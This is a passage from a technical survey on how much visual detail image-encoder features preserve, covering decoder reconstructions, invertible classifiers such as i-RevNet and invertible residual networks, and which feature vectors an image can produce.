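A higher PSNR is better, and 10 points correspond to a tenfold reduction in squared error. The last column converts each PSNR into a root-mean-square error on the scale from 0 to 255. The decoder's input also changed from the last layer's tokens alone to the sum of the tokens from the last K layers of DINOv3-L, a newer encoder with 24 layers.

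| Decoder input | rFID | PSNR | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (the original method) | 0.60 | 18.93 | 29 |
| Sum of the last 7 layers | 0.29 | 22.57 | 19 |
| Sum of the last 23 layers | 0.18 | 27.03 | 11 |
| Sum of the last 23 layers, more decoder training data | 0.16 | 29.13 | 9 |

The original method's rFID is about as good as SD-VAE's, but its pixel values are typically off by 29 steps out of 255, so a picture can look convincing and still differ considerably from its original. Copies made from the sum of 23 layers are much closer, with a typical error of 9 steps. By the argument about pairs, two photographs with the same summed tokens can differ by at most about 18 steps per pixel value if the decoder's error on both is typical. This is fairly strong evidence that the summed tokens nearly determine an ordinary photograph. For the last layer alone, the corresponding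 limit is 58 steps, which leaves room for large differences.

The residual connections probably explain much of the gain, because they make the sum of 23 layers contain the original patch embedding 23 times but the last layer's change only once. The sum therefore gives more weight to information close to the pixels. With eight layers, combining them through a fixed random matrix worked about as well as adding them (a PSNR of 23.36 against 23.30), so the benefit comes from including earlier layers, not from addition. Linear accuracy hardly changed, at 85.39% for the last layer and 85.24% for the sum of 23, so a classifier can do equally well on features that differ greatly in how much detail a decoder can recover from them.

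The additional training data lowered the squared error by about 38% without any change to the encoder, so at least that share of the earlier error came from the decoder. Decoder size also matters. With DINOv2-B features, Zheng and colleagues found that rFID improved from 0.58 with their smallest decoder to 0.49 with their largest. Scores are hard to compare across papers, since the original method has an rFID of 0.49 in one paper and 0.60 in the other.

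### How the training objective affects what a decoder recovers

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to predict masked parts of images, and to match its own outputs for different views of an image (self-distillation). The researchers trained a decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs with squared error alone, so each decoder approximates the average of the images that share a given set of tokens.

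Each rebuilt image's score is the cosine of the angle between its CLIP vector and the original image's. Images rebuilt from SigLIP2's features scored higher than those rebuilt from SigLIP's at all four resolutions, and also when a larger SigLIP2 model replaced CLIP in the scoring. The differences were consistent (p < 0.01 in every comparison), but with 1,000 test images even small differences can be this significant. The training data also differed, since SigLIP used only English captions and SigLIP2 used captions in several languages. The result fits MAE's high score, which suggests that training on tasks about the image itself preserves more visual detail than training to match captions.

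The cosine similarity between two images' CLIP vectors is unaffected by any difference that CLIP discards, so it mostly measures whether the rebuilt image has the same content as the original. LPIPS has a similar limitation because it depends on another network's activations. Decoders trained to reduce LPIPS can also have an advantage on it. Teterwak and colleagues found that the older decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox had a slightly better LPIPS score than their own (0.3092 against 0.3138, where lower is better), although people chose the newer decoder's images 87.5% of the time. They attribute this to the older decoder having been trained on a very similar measure.

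Both encoders gave better reconstructions at higher resolutions, even though at every resolution the tokens hold as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that a higher resolution makes the encoder more nearly invertible. The reconstructions may also improve because each 16 × 16 square covers a smaller part of the scene, so it usually contains less detail and is easier to predict.

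Decoders can also show where a network loses detail. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained inverse networks for several transformers and found that the representation changes gradually from layer to layer. A vision transformer trained to classify images and a transformer trained to detect objects differed in how well they preserved shapes and fine detail.

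### The summary vector keeps much less

A linear head usually receives a single summary vector, not the patch tokens. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) tried to invert DINOv2's summary vector, the CLS token, using Deep Image Prior, a form of the search method. It feeds fixed random noise into an untrained image-generating network and adjusts the network's weights, rather than the pixels, until the output image has the target CLS token. Such networks produce smooth, natural-looking structure more readily than static, so the architecture replaces the penalty R(x).

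After 20,000 steps, the result for a photograph of a dog had the right texture and general meaning, but the dog's pose and position were wrong. DINOv2 also has four register tokens, extra vectors that hold information about the whole image. Inverting these recovered slightly more of the layout but still misplaced objects. Calvo-González and Fleuret are not surprised that layout is lost, because DINOv2 is trained to keep its CLS token the same when an image is cropped, flipped or recoloured. Their evidence consists of example pictures, and it would be stronger with a measure of how closely the final images' tokens matched the target tokens, since a search that stopped early could also have got the layout wrong.

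The CLS token is still the better summary for classification. Labelling ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours was 81.92% accurate with the CLS token and 74.34% accurate with the average of the patch tokens.

Engstrom and colleagues inverted the feature vector of a supervised, adversarially trained classifier in 2019. According to Teterwak and colleagues, the search depended less on its starting image than such searches usually do, but the evidence was again a few examples. The reconstructions from logits are more extensive evidence that such a vector can contain colour, texture and some layout.

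A short vector can preserve an image's layout. Calvo-González and Fleuret trained a network to compress DINOv2's 256 patch tokens into 32 tokens of 64 numbers, or 2,048 numbers in total, the same as the number of features in ResNet-50. After expanding them and applying the decoder of Zheng and colleagues, they measured an rFID of 0.87, compared with 0.62 without compression. Their network was trained to preserve the patch tokens, which a classifier's loss does not require. The poor layout in images rebuilt from summary vectors is therefore probably due more to training than to the number of dimensions.

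### Why a good picture does not prove injectivity

The same compression experiment shows that an encoder can have many collisions and still allow convincing reconstructions. By the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, a continuous encoder with 2,048 outputs cannot be injective on the pixel cube. DINOv2-S, a smaller version of DINOv2, must also have collisions, because its 256 tokens of 384 numbers each give 98,304 numbers in total, while the squares they describe contain 150,528 pixel values. Zheng and colleagues still measured an rFID of 0.52 for it, close to the 0.49 of DINOv2-B.

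Part of the explanation is that the unavoidable collisions may involve only images unlike photographs. The rest is that decoders can add detail the features do not specify. If the features indicate grass but not the position of each blade, an adversarial loss rewards the decoder for drawing plausible blades, and rFID does not penalise it for putting them in the wrong places.

Such additions are easier to notice on images unlike those the decoder was trained on. Calvo-González and Fleuret applied the decoder of Zheng and colleagues, trained on ImageNet photographs, to simple computer graphics of a robot task. The shapes stayed in place, but the colours changed. They attribute the colour change to the difference between the graphics and the decoder's training images. DINOv2 may also encode colour imprecisely, with the decoder filling in colours typical of photographs. If a new decoder trained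 on the graphics still got the colours wrong, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

### Checks that separate the encoder from the decoder

Error on individual images is the most direct check, because it limits how much photographs with the same features can differ. SSIM can supplement PSNR by comparing brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and it equals 1 for identical images. Singh and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.806 for the sum of 23 layers, and 0.863 when the decoder is trained on more data.

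A second check is to encode the rebuilt image and compare its features with those of the original. In the two-pixel example, the best squared-error decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), whose feature is 0.5 instead of 1, so the rebuilt image is not in the preimage set. If the features match but the rebuilt image clearly differs from the original, the two images form an approximate collision. If the features do not match, the decoder may have caused the difference between the images.

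Teterwak and colleagues made a crude version of this check by classifying their rebuilt images. When the classifier had labelled the original correctly, it gave the rebuilt image the same label 54% of the time for the adversarially trained network and 49.3% for the standard one. About half of the rebuilt images did not preserve even the predicted class, so the wrong positions and orientations in them are weak evidence about what the logits omit. A researcher could test left-right orientation without the decoder by comparing the logits of a photograph with those of its mirror image.

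A decoder or search may rebuild an image well even from inaccurate features, so comparing the pictures alone can hide a large mismatch in the features. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of 64 photographs and then inverted them by search. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, they recovered close copies of the photographs even when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. At that level, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. One likely reason the search still works is that many of these layers hold more numbers than the image, so much of the noise is in directions that no small change to the image can produce, and the search cannot reproduce it.

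Generating several reconstructions from the same features also helps. Teterwak and colleagues kept the logits fixed and changed the 120 random numbers. The pose, size and position of objects changed, and some images flipped left to right, but almost none flipped upside down. The images varied more for the standard network than for the adversarially trained one. If a decoder has no random input, researchers can train it several times from different starting weights and compare the results.

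If a detail varies between reconstructions, the decoder could not determine it from the features. But a detail can stay the same without being encoded, because a decoder may always add the same typical background, and decoders trained on the same photographs are likely to add similar details. Comparing a reconstruction with the original reveals an added detail when it is wrong. When it happens to be right, a second photograph with an unusual background is a better test.

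## Image classifiers built to be invertible

When a decoder rebuilds an image badly, it is hard to tell whether the encoder lost the detail or the decoder failed to use it. Some researchers avoid this problem by designing the network with a known inverse, so they don't have to train a decoder.

### Blocks that subtraction can undo

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, split the numbers in each layer into two halves, x₁ and x₂. A reversible block computes

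y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small networks. To undo the block, a program runs the steps in the opposite order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

For example, let each half be a single number, with F(t) = t² and G(t) = max(0, t). The input (1, 3) gives y₁ = 1 + 9 = 10 and y₂ = 3 + 10 = 13. Going back, x₂ = 13 − 10 = 3 and x₁ = 10 − 9 = 1. The input can be recovered even though neither F nor G is injective (3 and −3 have the same square, for example), because the backward pass computes F and G again and never inverts them.

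Gomez and colleagues used reversible blocks to save memory during training. Training normally stores every layer's activations, but with reversible blocks a program can recompute them from the next layer, using about a third more arithmetic. Their network had an ImageNet error of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary ResNet of similar size. The whole network is not invertible, because a few layers shrink the grid of activations by skipping positions, which discards information.

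### Residual blocks that shrink distances

An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), and subtraction alone cannot undo it, because finding g(x) requires x. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, show that the block is still invertible if g shrinks distances, meaning that for some L below 1 and all inputs a and b,

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of g. If two inputs a and b had the same output, then a − b would equal g(b) − g(a), whose length is at most L times that of a − b. This is possible only if a = b, so the block is injective.

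To recover x from y = x + g(x), start with y as a first guess and repeat

new guess = y − g(old guess)

Each round multiplies the error by at most L. With g(x) = |x|/2, the input 4 gives the output 6. The guesses are 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on, and the error halves each time. The method converges for every y, so the block is also surjective onto all lists of the same length. Without the condition, a block may have collisions. For example, if g(x) = −2 max(0, x), for which L is 2, the inputs 1 and −1 both give −1.

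Behrmann and colleagues enforced the condition by scaling the weights of each convolution so that its largest singular value stayed at or below a chosen c. A mild constraint cost little accuracy, but a strong one cost more:

| Constraint | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| c = 0.9 | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| c = 0.5 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a similar drawback in networks that never increase distances. Gradients shrink as they pass through the layers, which limits the functions the network can express. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the invertibility condition to attention, so the condition is not limited to convolutional networks.

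### i-RevNet: an ImageNet classifier that keeps everything until the end

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) removed the remaining non-invertible steps from the reversible network of Gomez and colleagues. i-RevNet shrinks the grid without pooling or skipping positions. It takes each 2 × 2 square of positions and stacks the four values as separate channels, so a 224 × 224 × 3 image becomes a 112 × 112 × 12 grid that keeps all the original values.

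Of the two trained versions, the bijective one has 150,528 numbers at every layer and ends with a 7 × 7 × 3,072 grid. The injective one adds channels of zeros near the start, which doubles the size of every later layer.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 24.7% |
| Reversible network of Gomez and colleagues | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, injective | 181 million | 24.7% |
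| i-RevNet, bijective | 29 million | 26.7% |

Jacobsen and colleagues built two versions of their invertible classifier. One matched ResNet-50's accuracy but used about seven times as many parameters. The other, which is bijective, had a similar number of parameters to ResNet-50, and its error was two percentage points higher. They did little tuning and expect that more would narrow the gap between the two versions.

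"i-RevNet: Deep Invertible Networks" also measures how easy the classes are to separate at each depth. For 100 ImageNet classes, it averages each layer's values over all positions and trains a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the averages. In both a ResNet and the bijective i-RevNet, accuracy rises steadily with depth. At i-RevNet's last layer, accuracy drops noticeably only when fewer than about 200 principal components are kept.

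A layer can shrink a difference between images without removing it, so classes can become easier to separate without any loss of information. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues computed the singular values of the matrix that describes how small pixel changes affect the final grid. The largest 1,000 of the 150,528 singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of their squares, and the largest 10,000 for 97%. Most directions of pixel change therefore have a very small but nonzero effect on the final grid.

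i-RevNet shows that a deep network can succeed without discarding class-irrelevant information in its convolutional layers, although a common explanation for the success of deep networks is that they gradually discard it. i-RevNet still loses information after its last block, where it averages each channel over its 49 positions, applies a ReLU, and passes the resulting 3,072 features to a linear head with 1,000 outputs.

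If the encoder includes this averaging, it has collisions, which we can construct explicitly. We start with an image whose pixel values all lie strictly between 0 and 1. In one channel of its final grid, we add a small amount at one position and subtract it at another, which leaves the average unchanged. We then run the bijective network backwards. Because its inverse is continuous, a small enough change gives a different image in the pixel cube with exactly the same features. Yousefzadeh's argument from pooling, which was incomplete for ordinary networks, is therefore complete for this one.

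### One image's logits with another image's appearance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, removed the linear head so that the whole classifier is invertible. On ImageNet, 1,000 of its outputs are the logits, z_s. The rest, 149,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image, are the nuisance variables, z_n, which are not used for classification. The network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's (30.4%) but well above ResNet-50's.

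The split makes it easy to build images with identical logits. Let N be the network and N⁻¹ its inverse:

1. Run image a through the network and keep its logits, z_s(a).
2. Run image b through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z_n(b).
3. Compute the hybrid image N⁻¹(z_s(a), z_n(b)).

The hybrid has exactly the same logits as a. In the earlier example with two numbers, let y₁ be the logit and y₂ the nuisance variable. The input (1, 3) gives (10, 13), and (2, 1) gives (3, 4). The hybrid output (10, 4) combines the first input's logit with the second's nuisance variable, and it inverts to x₂ = 4 − 10 = −6 and x₁ = 10 − 36 = −26. Both values are negative although the original inputs had only positive values, so the method can produce pixel values outside the allowed range.

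On ImageNet, the hybrids look like b and much like ordinary photographs, occasionally with coloured blotches, but the network assigns them the same 1,000 probabilities as a. This method needs a single backward pass, while metamers of ordinary networks take thousands of gradient steps and match only approximately. It also turns a change in the directions the classifier ignores into an image, which the SING experiments could not do.

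The nuisance variables make up more than 99% of the output, so they would be expected to determine what the hybrid looks like. A test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is more informative. A new classifier trained only on the nuisance variables had an error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits. The nuisance variables therefore contained nearly all the information needed to identify the digit, even though the original classifier did not use them. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and attribute it to cross-entropy training, which rewards logits that predict the class but does not penalise class information in the nuisance variables.

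Their remedy adds a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the class from z_n. Let p be the probability the logits give to the correct class and q the probability the nuisance classifier gives it. The loss is

−log p + log q

The main network learns to lower this sum, and the nuisance classifier learns to raise it by predicting better. Another term pushes the logits and nuisance variables toward independence. After this training, replacing a digit's nuisance variables changed its style but not which digit it was.

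Jacobsen and colleagues also trained networks on digits with an added cue that revealed the class, then tested them without it. The cue was either a single pixel, whose position indicated the digit, or a background texture. All the networks had error rates below 1% when the cue was reliable.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
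| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

For the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The paper reports larger improvements, about 38 and 28 points, because it uses the ResNet as the baseline. An error of 60% is still very high. All these results are for digits, not photographs.

The training also apparently failed to meet an assumption of one of the paper's theorems. The theorem states that if the nuisance variables contain no information about the class, the logits contain all the class information in the image, even after certain changes to the data. But the paper lists an error of 27.70% for a classifier trained on the nuisance variables after the remedy, while guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. Unless the figure is really an accuracy, the classifier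 could still identify most of the digits from those variables.

### An inverse that exists but does not work

A function can have an exact inverse that a computer cannot use. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied this in affine blocks, which multiply as well as add:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · s(x₁) + t(x₁)

The block multiplies x₂ by s and adds t, so it is invertible whenever s is not zero. In the paper's small example, s is always 0.1 and t is 0.123456789. Each block shrinks the difference between two values of x₂ by a factor of ten, and adding t to each value fills the available digits. Since float32 stores about seven digits, inputs of 1 and 2 will usually have become the same stored number after about ten blocks. In exact arithmetic they remain different, but the inverse multiplies by ten at every block,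 which also multiplies any rounding error.

In general, if rounding changes the output by δ, the rebuilt input can be wrong by up to δ times the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, plus whatever rounding the backward pass adds. Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured this error:

| Type of block | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
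| Additive | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Affine | 89.07% | Infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Affine, with a stability penalty | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 |

The accuracies don't show that one of the networks has an unusable inverse. The penalty discourages large changes in the network's output after small random changes to its input, and large changes in the inverse's result after small random changes to the output. It fixed the problem without lowering accuracy.

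Whether inversion fails also depends on the images. Glow, an invertible image generator trained on CIFAR-10, could rebuild all the CIFAR-10 images, but its reconstruction error was infinite for 37.0% of a set of texture images, 24.9% of a set of scenes, and every image of random noise. A generator made of distance-shrinking residual blocks had no infinite errors on any of these images.

For those blocks, undoing x + g(x) enlarges an error by a factor of at most 1/(1 − L). This guarantee is weak in a deep network because the factors multiply. With c = 0.9 and three convolutions in each block, L is at most 0.73, so one block enlarges an error at most 3.7 times. Over the 54 blocks of the CIFAR networks in *Invertible Residual Networks*, the bound exceeds 10³⁰. The rebuilt images are better evidence that the inversion is accurate, since their errors were invisible after 5 to 20 rounds of the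 iteration.

i-RevNet's tiny singular values might suggest that it fails too, but its average relative error on ImageNet photographs was only 3 × 10⁻⁶. Its blocks only add and subtract, and the backward pass recomputes almost the same values of F that the forward pass added, so little error builds up. This accuracy applies to features that nobody has altered. Noise or compression could change the features in a direction with a tiny singular value, and the rebuilt image might then be very different.

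### Recent designs

*Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) combines a galaxy classifier with invertible layers to show how an image would have to change to get a different label, rather than to keep all the information in the image. Its training includes a penalty for poor reconstruction, which suggests that the whole path from pixels to label is not exactly invertible.

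Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, give up injectivity and keep surjectivity. Their block computes y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁), with s always positive, and then discards x₁. To go back, a small network r guesses x₁ from y, and the program solves for x₀:

x₀ = (y − t(r(y))) / s(r(y))

The result usually differs from the original input, but the network always maps it to exactly y in exact arithmetic, however bad the guess is. Every output therefore has at least one input, provided the inputs can be any real numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues train such a network to imitate an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits, and use it to steer an image generator towards chosen logits. They point out that the guarantees hold for the imitation but not for the original classifier.

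### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

i-RevNet undermines a tempting inference about ordinary networks. High accuracy and growing separation between classes are not evidence that a network has discarded information, because i-RevNet has both and discards nothing before its final averaging. But this doesn't show that ResNet-50 keeps the information, since nothing in its design forces it to.

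In a more direct test in *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann and colleagues trained the same architecture without the constraint on g and tried to invert it with the usual iteration. They recovered MNIST digits but not CIFAR images, and concluded that unconstrained networks are sometimes invertible but usually not. A failed iteration does not prove that two images have the same output, because the iteration also diverges for the block x + 2x = 3x, which is injective. These networks were also closer to being invertible than ResNet-50 is, because they had invertible downsampling, whereas ResNet-50 has max pooling, skipped positions, and a ReLU after every residual addition.

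There is better evidence for excessive invariance in ordinary networks. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust images until a standard ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same logits as an unrelated image, yet they still looked completely different from it. Matching logits are evidence about the classifier as a whole. The altered photographs of Sabour and colleagues are better evidence about the encoder, because their features nearly match those of other images.

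Another option is to convert a trained network into a reversible one. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this for language models to save memory, and one converted model reached 49% accuracy, against 50.36% for the original. Even if the same method worked for an image classifier, the conversion involves further training, so the exact inverse would apply only to the new network. An image recovered this way might contain details that the original network's features had lost.

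## Which feature vectors an image can produce

The bijective version of i-RevNet can run backwards from any final grid of numbers, so some image produces each grid if pixels can take any real value. This is not guaranteed for ordinary encoders. When pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, every continuous encoder has some feature vectors that no image can produce, and its architecture determines some of them.

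### The range is bounded

The pixel cube is closed and bounded, meaning that it contains its own boundary and has a finite size. A continuous function maps any such set to another one, so the set of feature vectors that a continuous encoder can produce from the cube is also closed and bounded, whatever the encoder's weights. These vectors therefore have a maximum length, and the encoder is not surjective onto all lists of d real numbers. For the same reason, ResNet-50 is not surjective onto all lists of 2,048 non-negative numbers.

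The range is closed, so if images can produce vectors arbitrarily close to a target, some image in the cube produces the target exactly. The range is also path-connected because the cube is, so a continuous path of reachable vectors connects the features of any two images. The straight line between those features may still leave the range.

The final LayerNorm of a vision transformer restricts the range further. It computes feature number i as

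γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ

where γᵢ and βᵢ are the learned scale and shift. The 768 numbers zᵢ have a mean of zero and a mean square of v/(v + ε). Here v is the variance of the token before normalisation, and ε is LayerNorm's small constant. The vector z therefore lies in a ball in 767 dimensions, and the scales stretch this ball into a solid ellipsoid centred near β. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and v is 1, the mean square is 0.999999, so a token with ordinary variance ends up almost exactly on the ellipsoid's surface. An average of several patch tokens can lie well inside it.

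### A transformer block can produce every output

Within the network, the situation is very different. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the residual blocks of a standard transformer are surjective for any weights. Such a block computes

y = x + g(LN(x))

where x and y are lists of d numbers, LN is LayerNorm, and g is any continuous function with d outputs. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a solid ball to itself maps at least one point to itself.

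1. However large x is, LN(x) lies in a fixed ball. Since g is continuous, its outputs on that ball never exceed some length M.
2. Choose any target y and let F(x) = y − g(LN(x)). No output of F is longer than R = ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius R into itself.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, some x satisfies F(x) = x, which means x = y − g(LN(x)).
4. Rearranging gives x + g(LN(x)) = y, so the block maps this x to the target.

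LayerNorm is trivial for a single number, so this one-dimensional example uses the bounded function 3 sin x in place of g(LN(x)). The function x + 3 sin x is continuous and never differs from x by more than 3. Its value is therefore at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13, so it equals 10 somewhere in between. The same argument works for every target, so the function is surjective. It is not injective, because 0.86, 3.14 and 5.42 all give about 3.14.

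The proof requires only that the normalisation be continuous and bounded, so it also covers alternatives to LayerNorm such as RMSNorm and GroupNorm. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the proof to lists of tokens, where g can mix information between tokens as attention does. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of these blocks can produce any list of tokens from some list of input tokens.

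The residual connection is essential for surjectivity. Jiang and Haghtalab show that two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU, without the residual connection and LayerNorm, are not surjective for a set of weights with positive volume. For example, the output of the network a·max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x) is never negative if a and c are both positive, and small changes to the weights do not change this.

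Softmax attention in language models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, is also provably not surjective for some weights. The first output depends only on the first token, and the second is a weighted average of contributions from both tokens. For some weights, making the second token's vector longer reduces the attention it pays to itself so quickly that its own contribution shrinks. The second output then stays bounded whenever the first does, so no input gives a small first output and a very large second one. A residual connection and LayerNorm avoid this problem, because the input x can be as large as necessary while the attention step changes it by only a bounded amount.

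### Why the theorem does not cover image encoders

The theorem applies only when there are as many outputs as inputs and the inputs can take any real value. An image encoder meets neither condition, because it reduces 150,528 pixel values to a much shorter feature vector, and the pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

What a model can output depends heavily on whether its inputs can be chosen freely. Jiang and Haghtalab made the language model GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data, by choosing its input vectors directly. Someone typing a prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to words in the vocabulary, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem does not directly apply to prompts.

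For a vision transformer that averages its patch tokens and has no CLS token, the limit on pixel values is the main obstacle to surjectivity. If pixel values could be any real numbers, a ViT-B/16 of this kind would be surjective onto the inside of the ellipsoid, provided its patch-embedding matrix is invertible. The matrix is square because each initial token has as many numbers as its patch has pixel values, and if it is invertible, every list of initial tokens comes from some image. By the theorem, the blocks can then produce any list of final tokens, including 196 identical tokens that the final LayerNorm maps to any given point inside the ellipsoid. The average of the outputs is that point. On the pixel cube, the initial tokens come from a bounded set, so this argument fails.

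For a CLS token, unlimited pixel values are not enough. Let c₀ be the token's constant starting value, including its position code. Each of the twelve layers changes the token twice. Its value before the final LayerNorm is

c₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₄

Each change a₁, a₂ and so on depends only on tokens that have just passed through LayerNorm, which keeps them in a fixed ball. Each change therefore has a maximum length, as g does in the proof above. If these maximum lengths are M₁ to M₂₄, the CLS token never moves further from c₀ than M₁ + … + M₂₄, however large the pixel values are. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there we can reach a distant target by choosing a distant x, whereas here the starting vector is fixed.

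The final LayerNorm rescales the CLS token, so a limit on the token's length doesn't necessarily limit its direction. If c₀ had a length of 10 and the changes added up to at most 5, the token could never turn more than 30° away from c₀. If the changes can add up to more than the length of c₀, this argument does not rule out any direction. Jiang and Haghtalab note in a related case that inputs covering a small region around zero are enough to produce every output of an idealised LayerNorm without ε, because rescaling a vector does not change its normalised version.

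| Encoder | Features for pixel values from 0 to 1 | Features for any real pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Never negative, bounded | Never negative, no general upper limit |
| ViT-B/16, average of patch tokens | Inside the ellipsoid | Every point inside the ellipsoid, if the patch embedding is invertible |
| ViT-B/16, CLS token | Inside the ellipsoid | Inside the ellipsoid, but possibly only part of it |

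### The dimension of the range

A bounded range can still have the full d dimensions, or it can be much thinner. Consider an encoder with two features. The first measures how much brighter the left half of an image is than the right half, and is zero if the left half is not brighter. The second does the same for the right half:

z₁ = max(0, left − right) and z₂ = max(0, right − left)

Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, but the two are never both positive. The range is two line segments that meet at (0, 0), so it has no area, and no image produces (0.5, 0.5).

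We can test whether the range has full dimension using the matrix J of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Suppose J has rank d at some image whose pixel values all lie strictly between 0 and 1. We can then choose d pixels whose columns in J are linearly independent and keep all other pixels fixed. By the inverse function theorem, small changes to these d pixels produce every feature vector in a small ball around the original one, so one such image is enough to prove that the range has positive volume. In the two-feature example, the test never succeeds, because wherever one half is brighter, one of the two rows of J is zero.

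For ResNet-50, suppose the encoder is linear plus a constant for all images within a distance ρ of the chosen one, and all those images lie in the cube. If the smallest singular value of J, s, is above zero, the range contains a ball of radius at least sρ around the chosen image's features. This radius can be very small, and full rank at one image is no evidence that images produce most non-negative lists. J can have rank 2,048 only if every feature responds to small changes in the pixels. If all 49 inputs to the final ReLU in a channel are negative, that feature's row in J is zero.

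The final LayerNorm of a vision transformer limits the rank to 767. At rank 767, the range contains a small ball within the 767-dimensional space that holds the ellipsoid. For a single token, one of these dimensions is nearly useless in practice, because it points inwards from the ellipsoid's surface and only ε allows movement in that direction. Without ε, the range of a single token would have at most 766 dimensions. With or without ε, the range has zero volume in the full 768-dimensional feature space.

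Photographs may fill much less of the feature space than all the images in the cube do. Yousefzadeh examined a ResNet with 64 features, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The feature vectors of all the test images lay outside the convex hull of the training features (the set of all their weighted averages), but usually close to it. For 78.3% of the test images, the hull was nearer than the closest boundary between two classes. These results don't show that the features span fewer than 64 dimensions, because a new point in 64 dimensions can easily fall outside the hull of many old ones even if the points vary in every direction.

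Linear measurements can't determine the dimension of a set of features either, because the set can have more principal components than dimensions. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but describing its points takes two coordinate axes.

### Searching for an image with a chosen feature vector

Many searches for near-collisions aim at the features of a real photograph, so at least one exact solution must exist. Yousefzadeh also tried targets that did not come from an image. He looked for the image closest to a reference image whose features equal a chosen vector t:

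minimise ‖x − reference‖ subject to f(x) = t

One of Yousefzadeh's examples starts from a photograph of a cat. In feature space, the nearest class boundary is the one between cat and bird, 2.546 away. He computed the nearest point on that boundary and searched for an image with those features. The image he found looked very different from the original. He also did this for the nearest point on the convex hull of the training features, which was only 0.508 away, and found an image that looked much more like the original cat.

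The second target is a weighted average of the features of training images, so the example suggests that an image can produce some of these averages. But this case is favourable, because the four training images with the largest weights were all cats and the target was very close to the features of a real photograph. An average of a cat's and a lorry's features would be a harder test. The main text doesn't report how closely the features matched the target or how often the search succeeded.

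He also found that moving in a straight line between the pixels of two cat photographs traced a highly curved path in feature space, so blending two images is not a reliable way to find an image with the average of their features.

### Edited features that no image produces

Researchers who edit a feature vector usually remove a component, add a concept direction, or average the vectors of two images. In the encoder that compares the two halves of an image, each of these edits can leave the range:

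- Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which would mean that each half is brighter than the other.
- Adding 0.3 to the second feature of (1, 0) gives (1, 0.3), which is just as impossible.
- If the head computes z₁ + z₂, its null direction is (1, −1). Removing the null-space part of (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5) again, with the same logit.

All three edited vectors are non-negative, so a check for negative entries would not flag them. Sometimes that check is enough to show that an encoder cannot produce a vector. In the earlier head with A = z₁ + z₃ and B = z₂ − z₃, removing the null-space part of (0, 0, 3) gives (1, −1, 2). The logits stay at 3 and −3, but an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot produce the −1. Yadid and colleagues remove null-space parts this way, and rendering the results with an image generator does not show whether any image has the edited features.

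For a vision transformer, almost every edit made after the final LayerNorm moves the vector out of the range, because it breaks the condition on the mean. Averaging two CLS vectors preserves this condition but shortens the normalised vector z. If the two normalised vectors are 60° apart, their average has a mean square of 0.75. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a CLS token could have this value only if its variance before normalisation were 3 × 10⁻⁶, meaning its 768 numbers were almost identical. Editing the token before the final LayerNorm keeps the output in the ellipsoid, but there may be no image that produces the edited token.

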